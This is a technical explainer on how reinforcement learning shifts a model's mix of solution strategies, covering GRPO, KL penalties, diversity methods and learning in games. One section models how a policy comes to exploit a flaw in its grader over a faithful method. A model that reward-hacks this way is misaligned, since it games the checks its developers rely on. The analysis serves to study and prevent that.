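Here κ is a speed. It is positive whenever the grader is better than chance, and with a perfect grader it shrinks to zero as failures disappear. The sum is the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers use the same strategy, and a strategy's share grows only while it exceeds that sum. Suppose five correct strategies have shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. The sum is 0.225, so the two most common strategies grow at first. As they grow, the sum rises too, until it exceeds the second strategy's share and that strategy starts to shrink. In the limit, only the strategy with the largest starting share survives, or several if they tied for the largest.

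By contrast, training pushes the remaining wrong answers towards an even spread, because the most common mistake is punished most often. A well-trained model's failures could therefore look quite varied even when its successes all use one method.

These results all depend on giving each strategy its own softmax logit. Geodesic lists other parameterisations as an open question and says its toy models are meant to build intuition, not to prove that language models behave this way. The natural policy gradient, which yields the replicator equation, would leave the ratio unchanged.

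### When luck breaks the tie

If algebra and full search both start at 15%, their shares stay equal under the equation above. But an actual run samples a finite number of rollouts, so one method will usually come up more often than the other.

Geodesic simulated this with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that resembles GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Each run had three actions, two of them equally rewarded and equally likely at the start. With small batches and a high learning rate, the final policies varied widely, and some runs ended mostly on one of the good actions while others ended mostly on the other. The final policies varied less with larger batches, a lower learning rate and more steps.

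Lowering the learning rate η reduces the effect of chance, even though training then takes more steps. Each step adds variance proportional to η², and the number of steps needed for a fixed amount of training is proportional to 1/η, so the accumulated variance is proportional to η. Dividing the learning rate by four halves the typical deviation, as does quadrupling the group size.

Policy gradient then amplifies an early lead. If one method is ahead 1.1 to 1 by luck while failures are still at 70%, the solution above puts its lead at 1.8 to 1 when failures reach 1% and 3.1 to 1 when they reach 0.1%. So chance can determine which method leads early on, but a method with a small lead takes a very long time to displace the other completely.

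Chance can decide which strategy prevails even under Cross's rule, whose average change matches the replicator equation exactly. Once the failing strategy has died out and two equally good methods remain, every draw earns 1 and moves the chosen method's share towards 1. Each method's share p stays the same on average, but each round adds a random change with variance α²p(1 − p), where α is the step size. The product p(1 − p) is multiplied on average by 1 − α² each round, so the learner eventually settles on one method. If algebra has a share of two thirds when the failing strategy dies out, it wins with probability two thirds. The average product halves in about 69 rounds with α = 0.1 and in about 6,900 with α = 0.01.

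GRPO and RLOO avoid this endless drift because a group in which every answer is correct does not change the shares. The sampling noise therefore fades as mistakes disappear, whereas genetic drift in a finite animal population continues until one type has taken over.

### A shortcut that pays more

Geodesic also considers a model that can complete a task faithfully or exploit a flaw in the grading. The faithful method earns 0.8 on average because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, while the shortcut always earns 1. When the two start with equal shares, the policy converges on the shortcut. When the shortcut starts out rare enough, the policy learns the faithful method first and switches to the shortcut later.

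Suppose the shortcut has a share of 5% and a reward of 1, the faithful method has a share of 25% and a reward of 0.8, and the other 70% of attempts fail. The average reward is 0.25, so the shortcut has an advantage of 0.75 and the faithful method has 0.55. Policy gradient multiplies each advantage by the strategy's share, which gives 0.0375 for the shortcut and 0.1375 for the faithful method, so the faithful method pulls further ahead although its reward is lower. But when the average reward reaches 0.8, the faithful method's advantage falls to zero while the shortcut's is still 0.2, and from then on the shortcut gains on the faithful method.

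The switch takes much longer when the shortcut has become rarer. Once ordinary failures are gone, leaving only the two methods, the shortcut's share h grows under softmax policy gradient at the rate 0.4h²(1 − h)². It takes about 270 units of time to grow from 1% to 50%, and about 2,500 to grow from 0.1% to 50%. Under the replicator equation, these times are 23 and 35. GRPO divides the policy-gradient times by roughly 2.5, but a shortcut that is ten times rarer still takes nearly ten times as long, because the faithful method sometimes fails, which keeps the spread of rewards from vanishing.

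So making a shortcut rare before training can delay it beyond the end of a training run, even though the shortcut always wins eventually in the ideal flow. Sampling makes this delay less reliable. In Geodesic's small-batch simulations, some starting points that led to the faithful method under the exact gradient led to the shortcut in a fraction of runs, because those runs happened to sample it early. To rule out the shortcut, a developer would need a larger margin than the average path suggests. Geodesic applies the same model to motives that produce identical rewarded behaviour.

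### What a KL penalty preserves

A penalty for moving away from the starting model might be expected to protect the starting mix of strategies. Whether it does depends on the rewards. Let qᵢ be the share of strategy i in the reference policy, Rᵢ its expected reward and β the penalty coefficient. Training then maximises:

Σᵢ pᵢRᵢ − β Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one strategy to another can't change the total, so the derivative Rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − β must be the same for every strategy. Solving for pᵢ gives:

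pᵢ = qᵢ exp(Rᵢ/β) / Z, and therefore p₁/p₂ = (q₁/q₂) exp((R₁ − R₂)/β)

The constant Z makes the shares add up to one. If R₁ equals R₂, the exponential is 1 and the two strategies return to their starting ratio. Algebra and full search would then end at two to one, as under the replicator equation.

When one strategy earns more reward than another, the penalty reduces its gain but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the reference policy uses the faithful method 99% of the time and the shortcut 1% of the time. With β = 0.1, the shortcut's reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies the ratio of shortcut to faithful answers by e², or 7.4, and the shortcut ends with a share of 7%. With β = 0.001, the value in *DeepSeek-R1*, the ratio is multiplied by e²⁰⁰, and the faithful method's share is effectively zero. The shortcut stays below half only if β is above 0.044.

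This version of the formula assumes that each strategy has a fixed success rate. Language-model training usually applies the penalty to whole texts, so the optimal policy can drop a strategy's failed texts and keep its successful ones. Strategy i's total share is then proportional to qᵢ(1 − sᵢ + sᵢ exp(1/β)), where sᵢ is its success rate in the reference policy. If the faithful method succeeds on a random 80% of attempts at each task, a small β shifts the ratio toward the shortcut by a factor of only 1.25. If the faithful method never succeeds on a fifth of the tasks, it has no successful texts to keep there, and the shortcut takes over on those tasks.

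The formula describes where training ends, but a real run may stop long before that. In the row of the table above where 1% of answers still fail, algebra leads full search by 14 to 1. With β = 0.001, policy gradient's push to widen that ratio is about 30 times as strong as the penalty's push to narrow it. The penalty would begin to restore the ratio only once almost no answers failed. Replacing the reference during training, as DeepSeek-AI did, also makes the current ratio the new target, however lopsided it is.

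### Does concentration cause collapse?

In an October 2026 preprint, Huang and colleagues argue that losing redundant solution methods eventually makes accuracy collapse. They trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, its variants DAPO and GSPO, and GRPO plus a divergence penalty. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME, a competition mathematics test, rose and later fell abruptly under all four training methods. After the collapse, the models were less able to use different solution methods when prompted to do so.

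Their explanation combines two theorems. The concentration theorem is about a single question. It assumes that accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1, that the training and test questions are large samples from the same distribution, and that the algorithm samples from a fresh policy at every step. It also requires a chain of scales:

η ≪ clipping threshold < 1 ≪ L ≪ 1/η ≪ L³

Here η is the learning rate and L is the length of an answer in tokens. A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with answers of 1,000 tokens would meet these conditions. When they hold, there is a high probability that one strategy reaches nearly the whole share within far fewer than L steps and stays dominant until step 1/η.

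The proof sums the couplings between rollouts to get an equation of replicator form for the strategies' shares. In this equation, a strategy's fitness depends on how its gradients align with those of rewarded rollouts on every training question, not simply on its own reward. The proof then treats the couplings and advantages as constant for a short window and shows that an advantage-weighted average of the shares keeps rising until one strategy dominates.

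That last step fails for equally rewarded strategies. If two strategies have the same advantage, the average stops rising once they hold the whole share between them, however they divide it. Huang and colleagues exclude this case with a lemma that exact ties have probability zero. But a grader that gives 1 for every correct answer routinely creates exact ties, as it does between algebra and full search. The lemma's proof makes an exception for strategies with an exact structural symmetry, and it relies on a continuously varying quantity that needn't vary under plain GRPO. Near-ties are also a problem, because the main proof needs a large upward drift and the lemma only shows that the drift isn't zero. As shown above, policy gradient does concentrate the share among equal strategies, but it does so through the widening ratio and much more slowly.

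The second theorem gives a minimum number of strategies. If a model answers a fraction a of N test questions correctly, the total number of strategies it can use across all the questions must be at least about:

m × N^(a − γ)

In this formula, m is the smallest number of strategies any question had at the start, and γ is the probability that a strategy for one question produces the correct answer to another. The argument comes from information theory. If each question has a different answer, a correct solution identifies its question, and a small set of strategies can't carry enough information to identify every question.

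The total counts strategies over all N questions, so a model with only one strategy per question still has N. With 500 questions, 80% accuracy, γ = 0 and four equally common strategies per question at the start, the constant from the proof gives a minimum of about 185, well below the 500 that remain if each question keeps one strategy. The concentration theorem can therefore hold on every question without violating the minimum. Huang and colleagues report that all the models they tested, from 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, satisfy the bound, but this is weak evidence about collapse because the bound is so easy to meet.

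The two proofs have a more basic conflict over how much shares change per step. To show that one strategy takes over within L steps, the concentration proof requires changes of order ηL² per step, while the proof of the minimum assumes changes of order η. For answers of 1,000 tokens (L = 1,000), these differ by a factor of a million. With η = 10⁻⁶, and ignoring constants, a strategy would take over in about one step under the first estimate, while probabilities would change by about 0.1% over a thousand steps under the second. Huang and colleagues conclude from the clash between the theorems that high accuracy can't last, but the clash could just as well come from these incompatible estimates.

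Concentration on one method doesn't by itself explain why accuracy falls in Huang and colleagues' experiments, since a model that always used algebra on x² − y² = 45 would always be right. Some other fault in long training runs might cause the loss of both methods and accuracy. Huang and colleagues note that concentration need not lead to collapse on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, because γ is close to 1 when there are only four possible answers.

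### The warning index and Mesh Learning

Huang and colleagues also propose a warning signal, the *Mirrored Entanglement Index*. For each of G rollouts, let vᵢ be the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's output logits. The index is:

‖Σᵢ vᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖vᵢ‖²

The index is about 1 when the gradients are unrelated and G when they are identical. The researchers measured its normal variation in two untrained Qwen models on three datasets and set the alarm threshold three standard deviations above its normal level, at 1.013. In the GRPO run they show, the index exceeded that threshold early in training, well before accuracy fell.

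With 16 rollouts of similar gradient size, the alarm threshold of 1.013 corresponds to an average cosine similarity between gradients of about 0.001. The alarm is therefore very sensitive, and an early crossing shows that the model has left its starting state but not that it is about to fail. The supporting theorems show that parameter gradients become similar when one strategy dominates or when logit gradients are similar. Neither theorem proves that a high index implies a dominant strategy, and repetitive wording might also raise the index.

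Their remedy, *Mesh Learning*, has two parts. First, before training, another language model writes four short descriptions of possible methods for each question. The model being trained then produces a separate group of answers for each description. Second, a balancing penalty compares how much the log-probability of each method's correct answers has grown since training began, slowing the methods that have grown fastest and boosting those that have grown least. The penalty is lowest when the growth is equal across methods, which would preserve their starting ratios much as the replicator equation does.

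The gains over the best standard method are largest on AIME. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2026 AIME test rose from 43.3% to 56.7%, or four more questions out of 30. It gained 5 points on the 2025 test and 2 to 3 points on MATH-500 and GPQA. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 1.6 to 3.4 points across the four tests, and the Phi model gained 3.3 to 11.5. At 128 attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B's advantage on the two AIME tests was about 30 points. This is better evidence of preserved alternatives than single-attempt accuracy is.

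Adding the method descriptions to the standard algorithms without the balancing penalty produced little or no gain, so the penalty seems to matter. The remedy may work even if the theory behind it is wrong. But the results come from models with a few billion parameters, and the AIME tests are so small that a few questions can change the score a lot.

### Rewarding variety

A more common remedy is an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the model for spreading probability over many options. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows its main weakness in a toy task where the learner makes three choices in a row, each from four actions. Six of the 64 possible sequences earn a reward. GRPO ended with only one of the six. GRPO with an entropy bonus found all six, but its accuracy was only 48%, because the bonus also spread probability to actions that don't lead to a reward.

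Their own method, CaSP, protects only options to which the model already gives a reasonable probability. When an answer is correct, CaSP takes a small part of the credit for each chosen token and divides it among the few most probable tokens at that position. When an answer is wrong, CaSP increases the penalty if the chosen token was the most probable one. Penalising a less likely token can make the most probable token even more dominant, because it receives most of the probability that the penalised token loses. CaSP makes these changes only at positions where the model is relatively uncertain. In the toy task, it kept all six solutions with 100% accuracy.

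Peng and colleagues then compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 76.4% |
| GRPO | 41.7% | 76.1% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 39.8% | 78.1% |
| Reward based on Pass@K | 39.8% | 80.1% |
| Learning from wrong answers only | 39.5% | 80.3% |
| KL penalty on selected tokens (KL-Cov) | 42.5% | 79.0% |
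| CaSP | 43.4% | 80.5% |

A reward based on Pass@K comes closest to rewarding novelty. It credits a set of attempts if at least one succeeds, so a rare method that solves an otherwise unsolved problem earns more than another use of a common method. This reward raised coverage by 4 points over GRPO but lowered single-attempt accuracy by about 2 points. Training only on wrong answers had a similar effect, since it never directly reinforces the most common method. KL-Cov and CaSP improved both coverage and single-attempt accuracy.

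GRPO hardly reduced coverage on this model. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, it reduced coverage at 128 attempts from 75.9% to 71.6%, and adding the entropy bonus lowered it slightly further, to 70.4%. CaSP reached 76.5% and raised single-attempt accuracy to 49.0%, from 46.5% with GRPO. On Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, CaSP improved on GRPO by only about one point on each measure. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, CaSP reduced the loss of coverage but did not eliminate it. Qwen2.5-7B's coverage at 128 attempts was 94.2% before training, 86.8% after GRPO and 92.1% after CaSP.

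None of these figures measures whether the model kept several methods for the same problem. CaSP also depends on the model's current ranking of tokens, so it can't directly bring back an unusual method whose first token has already dropped off the candidate list. The researchers tried lists of up to five candidates and found that longer lists eventually hurt both measures.

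## What changes when other learners determine the payoff?

A model that solves x² − y² = 45 with algebra earns a reward of 1, no matter how often it uses algebra or what other models do. In a game, an action's payoff depends on what the other players choose, so if they are learning too, the payoff changes during training. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*. A bird that fights over food does well among birds that back down but badly among other fighters, so fighting becomes less beneficial as more birds do it.

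A learner can still treat the other players as part of its environment and use an ordinary training algorithm. But as Garrido-Merchán notes, it then faces a fixed learning problem only if the others have stopped changing. If two players learn at once, each needs its own equation. Let xᵢ be the first learner's share of action i and yⱼ the second learner's share of action j. The matrices A and B hold their payoffs, so (Ay)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼyⱼ is what action i earns on average against the second learner. The *two-population replicator equations* are:

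dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ay)ᵢ − Σₖ xₖ(Ay)ₖ]

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ [(Bx)ⱼ − Σₖ yₖ(Bx)ₖ]

Börgers and Sarin proved that two learners using Cross's rule follow these equations in the small-step limit. In *self-play*, a learner plays a symmetric game against a copy of itself, so x and y are equal and one equation is enough.

When payoffs are fixed, the average payoff never falls under the replicator equation, because its rate of change equals the variance of payoffs across strategies. But learning can make everyone worse off when a strategy's payoff depends on how common each strategy is.

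### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Let x be the share of cooperation in self-play. Cooperating earns 3x and defecting earns 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x, so:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3x − 1 − 4x) = −x(1 − x)(1 + x)

The right side is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so cooperation dies out from any mixed start. In the exact solution, x/√(1 − x²) shrinks in proportion to e⁻ᵗ, so cooperation falls from 90% to 10% in about 3 units of time. The average payoff, 1 + 3x − x², falls from 2.89 to 1.29 over that time. It falls because the opponent makes the same changes as the learner, even though each small change would raise the learner's payoff if the opponent stayed the same.

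Defection is a *dominant* action here, meaning that it gives a higher payoff than cooperation whatever the other player does. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that dominated actions die out under a broad class of reinforcement dynamics that includes the replicator equation. Mutual defection is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

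Cooperation can survive if the players meet repeatedly and can react to each other. Suppose a match lasts ten rounds and the learner chooses between always defecting and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each and two defectors earn 10 each. When the two strategies meet, the defector earns 14 and tit-for-tat earns 9. If x is now the share of tit-for-tat, then:

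dx/dt = x(1 − x)(17x − 1)

Tit-for-tat takes over if it starts above 1/17, or about 6%, and dies out if it starts below.

Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning, Collusion, and the Folk Theorem*, prove a more general result for repeated games that end with a small fixed probability after each round. The players remember a limited number of rounds and learn by replicator dynamics or one of several related rules. For any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as it can guarantee itself (1 per round in the prisoner's dilemma), some combination of strategies yields those payoffs and attracts learners that start close enough to it. Players can therefore learn to cooperate, and competing sellers can learn to set collusive prices. The theorem doesn't specify how close the learners must start, so it shows what they could end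 up doing rather than what they usually will do.

Repeated games also contain many strategies that differ only in situations that never arise. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation get the same payoff against each other, so selection favors neither. If unconditional cooperation becomes common enough by chance, defection becomes advantageous again.

### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag earn 4 each, a player who hunts stag alone earns 0, and a player who hunts hare always earns 3. If x is the share of stag, stag earns 4x and hare earns 3, so in self-play:

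dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3)

A learner ends up always hunting stag if it starts above x = 0.75 and always hunting hare if it starts below. Under the replicator equation with fixed payoffs, the better strategy eventually takes over from any positive share, but here the starting share determines which strategy is better. Softmax policy gradient has the same threshold in self-play because, with two actions, it differs from the replicator equation in the speed of change but not the direction.

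When two learners adapt separately, a high starting probability of stag in one can partly make up for a lower one in the other. The ratio x³(1 − x) / [y³(1 − y)] stays constant under the two-population equations, so it can be used to trace the boundary between the two outcomes. If one learner starts at 90% stag, both end on stag as long as the other starts above about 54%.

Both pure outcomes are Nash equilibria, but hare is safer. Against an opponent who is equally likely to do either, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 3. Game theorists call hare the *risk-dominant* equilibrium and stag the *payoff-dominant* one. According to Garrido-Merchán, noisy learners select the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is one of the known failures of independent learning. This happens roughly because it takes much larger random shocks to move hare hunters to the threshold than to move stag hunters there.

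### Why some games cycle

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ. If the matcher shows heads with probability x and the other player with probability y, the equations are:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)

dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(4x − 2)

Suppose the matcher favours heads. The other player shifts towards tails, the matcher follows, the other player returns to heads, and the cycle repeats. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant throughout, so the players' strategies move in a closed loop around the equilibrium, where both players mix evenly, and never converge to it.

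The average over a loop is nevertheless exactly the equilibrium. The first equation can be rewritten as:

d/dt ln[x/(1 − x)] = 4y − 2

The logarithm returns to its starting value after a full loop, so 4y − 2 averages zero over the loop and y averages 1/2. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm extend this result to a wide class of reinforcement dynamics in zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. The guarantee covers only the average, so a matcher whose training stops when x is 0.9 will still lose 0.8 per round to anyone who always shows tails.

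Rock-paper-scissors cycles for the same reason. Let a win pay a, a tie 1 and a loss 0. In self-play, the product of the three shares, which is largest when all three are equal, obeys:

d/dt ln(x₁x₂x₃) = (a/2 − 1)(3 Σᵢ xᵢ² − 1)

The second bracket is zero at the even mix and positive elsewhere. If a is 2, as in the children's game, the product stays constant and the shares circle. If a is above 2, the shares spiral inwards. If a is below 2, they spiral outwards until each action in turn has nearly the whole share. When two separate learners play the game, the paths needn't close, but *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* describes them as recurrent, meaning they repeatedly return arbitrarily close to where they began.

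Actual learners take steps of finite size, which pushes them outwards. In matching pennies, the loops are convex curves when plotted in logits, and each update moves the learners along a straight line tangent to their current loop, so they end up outside it. For multiplicative weights with learning rate η, the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of about exp(πη) per loop near the centre, an increase of 37% for η = 0.1 and 3% for η = 0.01. Lowering the learning rate slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. Zhang and colleagues point out that this drift towards the edge causes numerical errors, especially when the equilibrium is close to the edge.

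Players' average policies can converge even when their current policies keep moving, as they do under multiplicative weights. A learner's *regret* is the difference between what the best single action would have earned over all rounds and what the learner actually earned. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' regret per round goes to zero, their average policies approach a Nash equilibrium. Multiplicative weights meets this condition with a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t.

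With three or more actions, the time average of play under softmax policy gradient can fail to reach the equilibrium. Under the replicator equation, the log-ratio of two shares changes at a rate equal to the payoff difference, so that difference must average zero over a loop that returns the shares to their starting values. Under policy gradient, the log-ratio changes at the rate pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ, which can average zero even when the payoff difference doesn't. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this in a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, where the time average reaches the equilibrium under the replicator equation but not under policy gradient.

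### Chaos

In matching pennies, two quantities change, x and y, and one product is conserved, so the learners' strategies move along a curve. When two learners play rock-paper-scissors, four quantities change, so one conservation law confines the strategies to a three-dimensional surface, where their paths can be chaotic.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found that two reinforcement learners playing a zero-sum game displayed *Hamiltonian chaos*. The dynamics conserve a quantity, as a frictionless mechanical system conserves energy, but two nearly identical starting points can soon lead to quite different behaviour. Whether a path was simple or chaotic depended on where it began.

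In the follow-up paper, *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, the two players have tie payoffs ε_X and ε_Y, and the game is zero-sum when ε_X = −ε_Y. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte, 2020) describes it as established that ordinary rock-paper-scissors is not chaotic under either the one-population or the two-population replicator equation. So the chaos between two players seems to depend on ties that favour one of them. Griffin and colleagues found chaos in the ordinary game with three populations, each playing against the other two. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) finds the same energy-like structure in zero-sum games on networks generally.

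The results above assume perfect memory, in which every past reward counts equally. *Coupled Replicator Equations* reports that when learners gradually forget old rewards, the system generally no longer conserves any quantity and can settle into repeating cycles or a different kind of chaos that draws in trajectories from nearby starting points.

Chaos also appears in games with no special structure. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) summarises a 2013 result by Galla and Farmer, who found chaos in games with many actions, with so many dimensions that the learning was essentially random and unpredictable. The 2017 paper found a simpler chaos in games with only two actions per player. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2018), Sanders, Farmer and Galla drew payoffs at random and kept them fixed while the players learned. For games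 with many actions, they calculated the region of parameter values in which learning converges to a stable fixed point, and found that it shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. Random payoffs are a poor model of most real interactions, so this result describes typical complicated games rather than any particular one.

*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* notes that in Sato and colleagues' zero-sum game, each player earns its equilibrium payoff on average even though play is chaotic. With large fixed step sizes, however, learners can do worse than at equilibrium. Suppose many drivers choose between two roads, the delay on each road equals the share of drivers using it, and everyone updates by multiplicative weights. An even split gives the lowest average delay, 0.5. The even split becomes unstable if the learning rate exceeds 4, and at a rate of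 6 the drivers swing between 93% on one road and 93% on the other, which raises the average delay to 0.87. In the *Heterogeneity* paper's population games, play becomes chaotic and average performance is worse than at equilibrium, even though the players' interests largely agree.

### Q-learning's mutation term

A Q-learner keeps an estimate Qᵢ of what each action earns and moves it part of the way towards each new reward. It then chooses actions by a softmax over Qᵢ/T, where the *temperature* T controls how random the choices are. If every estimate updates equally often, then on a suitable time scale dQᵢ/dt = fᵢ − Qᵢ, where fᵢ is the current payoff. Using Qᵢ/T as the logit in the softmax formula gives:

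dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ [(fᵢ − f̄)/T − (ln pᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ)]

Tuyls and colleagues derived an equation of this form in 2003. The first term is the replicator equation multiplied by 1/T. The second is the mutation-like term, which doesn't depend on payoffs. It raises the share of a rare action, because ln pᵢ is then strongly negative, and lowers the share of a very common one. This term comes from the −Qᵢ in the learning rule, which gradually reduces the weight of old rewards. A replicator learner keeps accumulating payoffs, so a small difference per round eventually produces an enormous difference in logits, but a Q-learner's estimates can only differ by as much as the payoffs do.

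This moves the resting points. The bracket is zero for every action when pᵢ is proportional to exp(fᵢ/T), so each action keeps some share even if it is dominated. In the prisoner's dilemma above, self-play settles at 0.6% cooperation with T = 0.2, at 10% with T = 0.5 and at 23% with T = 1. With fixed payoffs, the solution is the same as under a KL penalty towards an even mix, with T in place of β.

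In the stag hunt, the term can remove the stag equilibrium. At T = 0.2, the learner needs to start above 83% stag, instead of 75%, to keep hunting stag. Above T = 0.28, the stag equilibrium no longer exists, and the learner drifts to hare even if it starts at 99% stag. In matching pennies, the term's pull towards an even mix damps the cycles, and the players settle at the equilibrium.

The derivation ignores that ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action it has just chosen. Estimates for rarely chosen actions are therefore outdated, and the path to the resting point can differ from the derived one.

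Unlike biological mutation, the Q-learning term can't bring back an action whose share is exactly zero, because pᵢ ln pᵢ is then zero too. *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty, 2023) derives the full replicator-mutator equation from learning rules in which players make mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, these mistakes sometimes produced cycles or chaos, and sometimes suppressed chaos and led the players to the Nash equilibrium.

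### Recovering a nearly abandoned strategy

When opponents change, a strategy that a learner has almost given up may become the best one again. Hennes and colleagues used a small test to measure how quickly softmax policy gradient responds to such a change. The learner is the matcher in matching pennies, and the opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. After each round the learner is told what every action would have earned, so there is no sampling noise. The learner also has a third action, forfeiting, which always loses.

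Policy gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds when there was no forfeit option. Adding the option made regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though the researchers tuned the step size separately for each length. Multiplicative weights, which they call Hedge, had nearly constant regret in both cases.

Forfeiting never helps the learner, but having the option slows its recovery after the switch. Late in the heads phase, suppose tails and forfeiting each have a small share ε. With a learning rate of 1 and small steps, the gap between the logits of heads and tails widens at a rate of 6ε, partly because forfeiting lowers the average reward and so raises heads' advantage. After the switch, heads and forfeiting earn the same, so forfeiting no longer contributes and the gap closes at only 4ε. Recovery therefore takes about 1.5 times as long as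 the heads phase. The heads phase lasts for 40% of the rounds, so recovery takes up the remaining 60%. Without the forfeit option, both rates are 4ε and the learner recovers after 80% of the rounds.

*Neural replicator dynamics*, or NeuRD, changes one line of the algorithm. Softmax policy gradient raises the logit of action i by ηpᵢAᵢ, and NeuRD raises it by ηAᵢ. In a neural network, this means following the gradient of the logits instead of the gradient of the probabilities. With one logit per action and known payoffs, NeuRD is exactly multiplicative weights, which approaches the replicator equation as the steps shrink. In a larger network, it amounts to using the natural gradient at the softmax output and the ordinary gradient everywhere else, which avoids the computationally intensive matrix calculation that the full natural gradient requires.

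The change has two practical drawbacks. NeuRD needs to estimate the payoff of every action, including those the learner didn't take, so it uses a second network to predict them. The logits can also grow without limit, so Hennes and colleagues block updates that would push them past a set threshold.

The experiments measured performance by *NashConv*, the total amount that players could gain by switching to their best responses, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the payoffs changed every 1,000 iterations, but the learners were not reset. The NashConv of NeuRD's average policy fell in all three phases, while policy gradient's levelled off. In Leduc poker, a simplified game with 936 distinct decision situations, NeuRD also came closer to equilibrium than policy gradient, and did so sooner.

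The tests with neural networks used Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and the bidding game Goofspiel. Each policy was a small two-layer network. The researchers repeated every experiment from 40 random initialisations and reversed the sign of all rewards every 330,000 iterations, so that the best play became the worst. NeuRD converged faster than plain softmax policy gradient in all three games and reached a lower final NashConv. It was also less sensitive to the strength of the entropy regularisation, which both algorithms needed for their current policies to converge. NeuRD's advantage is clear in these tests, but the paper doesn't compare it with stronger variants of policy gradient, and all three games are small.

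### Growth that doesn't depend on the current share

Even the replicator equation is slow to revive a strategy that has become very rare. Zhang and colleagues' experience-replay learner can instead follow the *Brown–von Neumann–Nash* (BNN) equation:

dxᵢ/dt = [Aᵢ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [Aⱼ]₊

Here [Aᵢ]₊ is strategy i's advantage if positive and zero otherwise. The growth term doesn't include xᵢ. If a strategy with a share of 0.1% has an advantage of 0.5 and no other strategy is above average, its share grows at a rate of about 0.5 under BNN and 0.0005 under the replicator equation. Their learner can also follow the *Smith* equation, in which each strategy loses share to every strategy that earns more. Both equations converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games, where the replicator equation cycles.

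The equations replace negative values with zero, so noisy single rewards would bias the learner's updates. The learner therefore averages the rewards of its last K attempts. Zhang and colleagues prove that its path approaches the BNN or Smith path as K grows, if the step size α shrinks fast enough that αK goes to zero. The average is then accurate, and the policy barely changes while the learner collects the rewards. In their simulations of matching pennies and biased rock-paper-scissors, with K = 1,000 and α = 0.00001, the learners closely followed the predicted paths to equilibrium.

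A harder test gradually varied the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors over 2.7 million steps, making one pairing after another count up to six times as much as the others. The strategy learned by Cross's rule circled at first. When the equilibrium moved, the circles widened until the learner almost stopped playing some actions. By step 2.1 million, its NashConv was more than a third of the maximum, worse than playing at random. Both experience-replay learners kept approaching the moving equilibrium. The Smith version was faster, but the BNN version ended up closer.

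A strategy with a share of 0.1% is missing from about 37% of buffers of 1,000 attempts. When it is missing, the learner assumes its reward is zero. In rock-paper-scissors, zero can be above the average reward, which would bring the strategy back because of an assumed reward rather than an observed one.

### Simulating a whole population

Most of these results concern two learners. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2026), in *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, simulated populations of 200,000 agents, each with its own softmax policy. Their 2024 preprint, *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, explains that at every step the program pairs all the agents at random, each pair plays a one-shot game, and every agent updates its policy using its exact expected payoff. The starting policies are close to an even mix.

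The researchers compared policy gradient with *learning with opponent-learning awareness* (LOLA), in which an agent predicts how its own policy will affect its opponent's next policy-gradient step. In the stag hunt, a LOLA agent therefore takes into account that hunting stag more often will lead its partner to do so too.

| Game | Policy gradient | LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | All hunt hare | All hunt stag |
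| Hawk-Dove | Near-pure hawks and near-pure doves | The same, but the average takes longer to settle |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Three equal groups, each playing almost only one action | Every agent mixes evenly |

The stag hunt result depends on the payoff for stag. Because the agents start out choosing stag about half the time, policy gradient should also learn to choose it if its payoff is more than twice that of hare. In mixed populations, having enough LOLA agents led the policy-gradient agents to choose stag.

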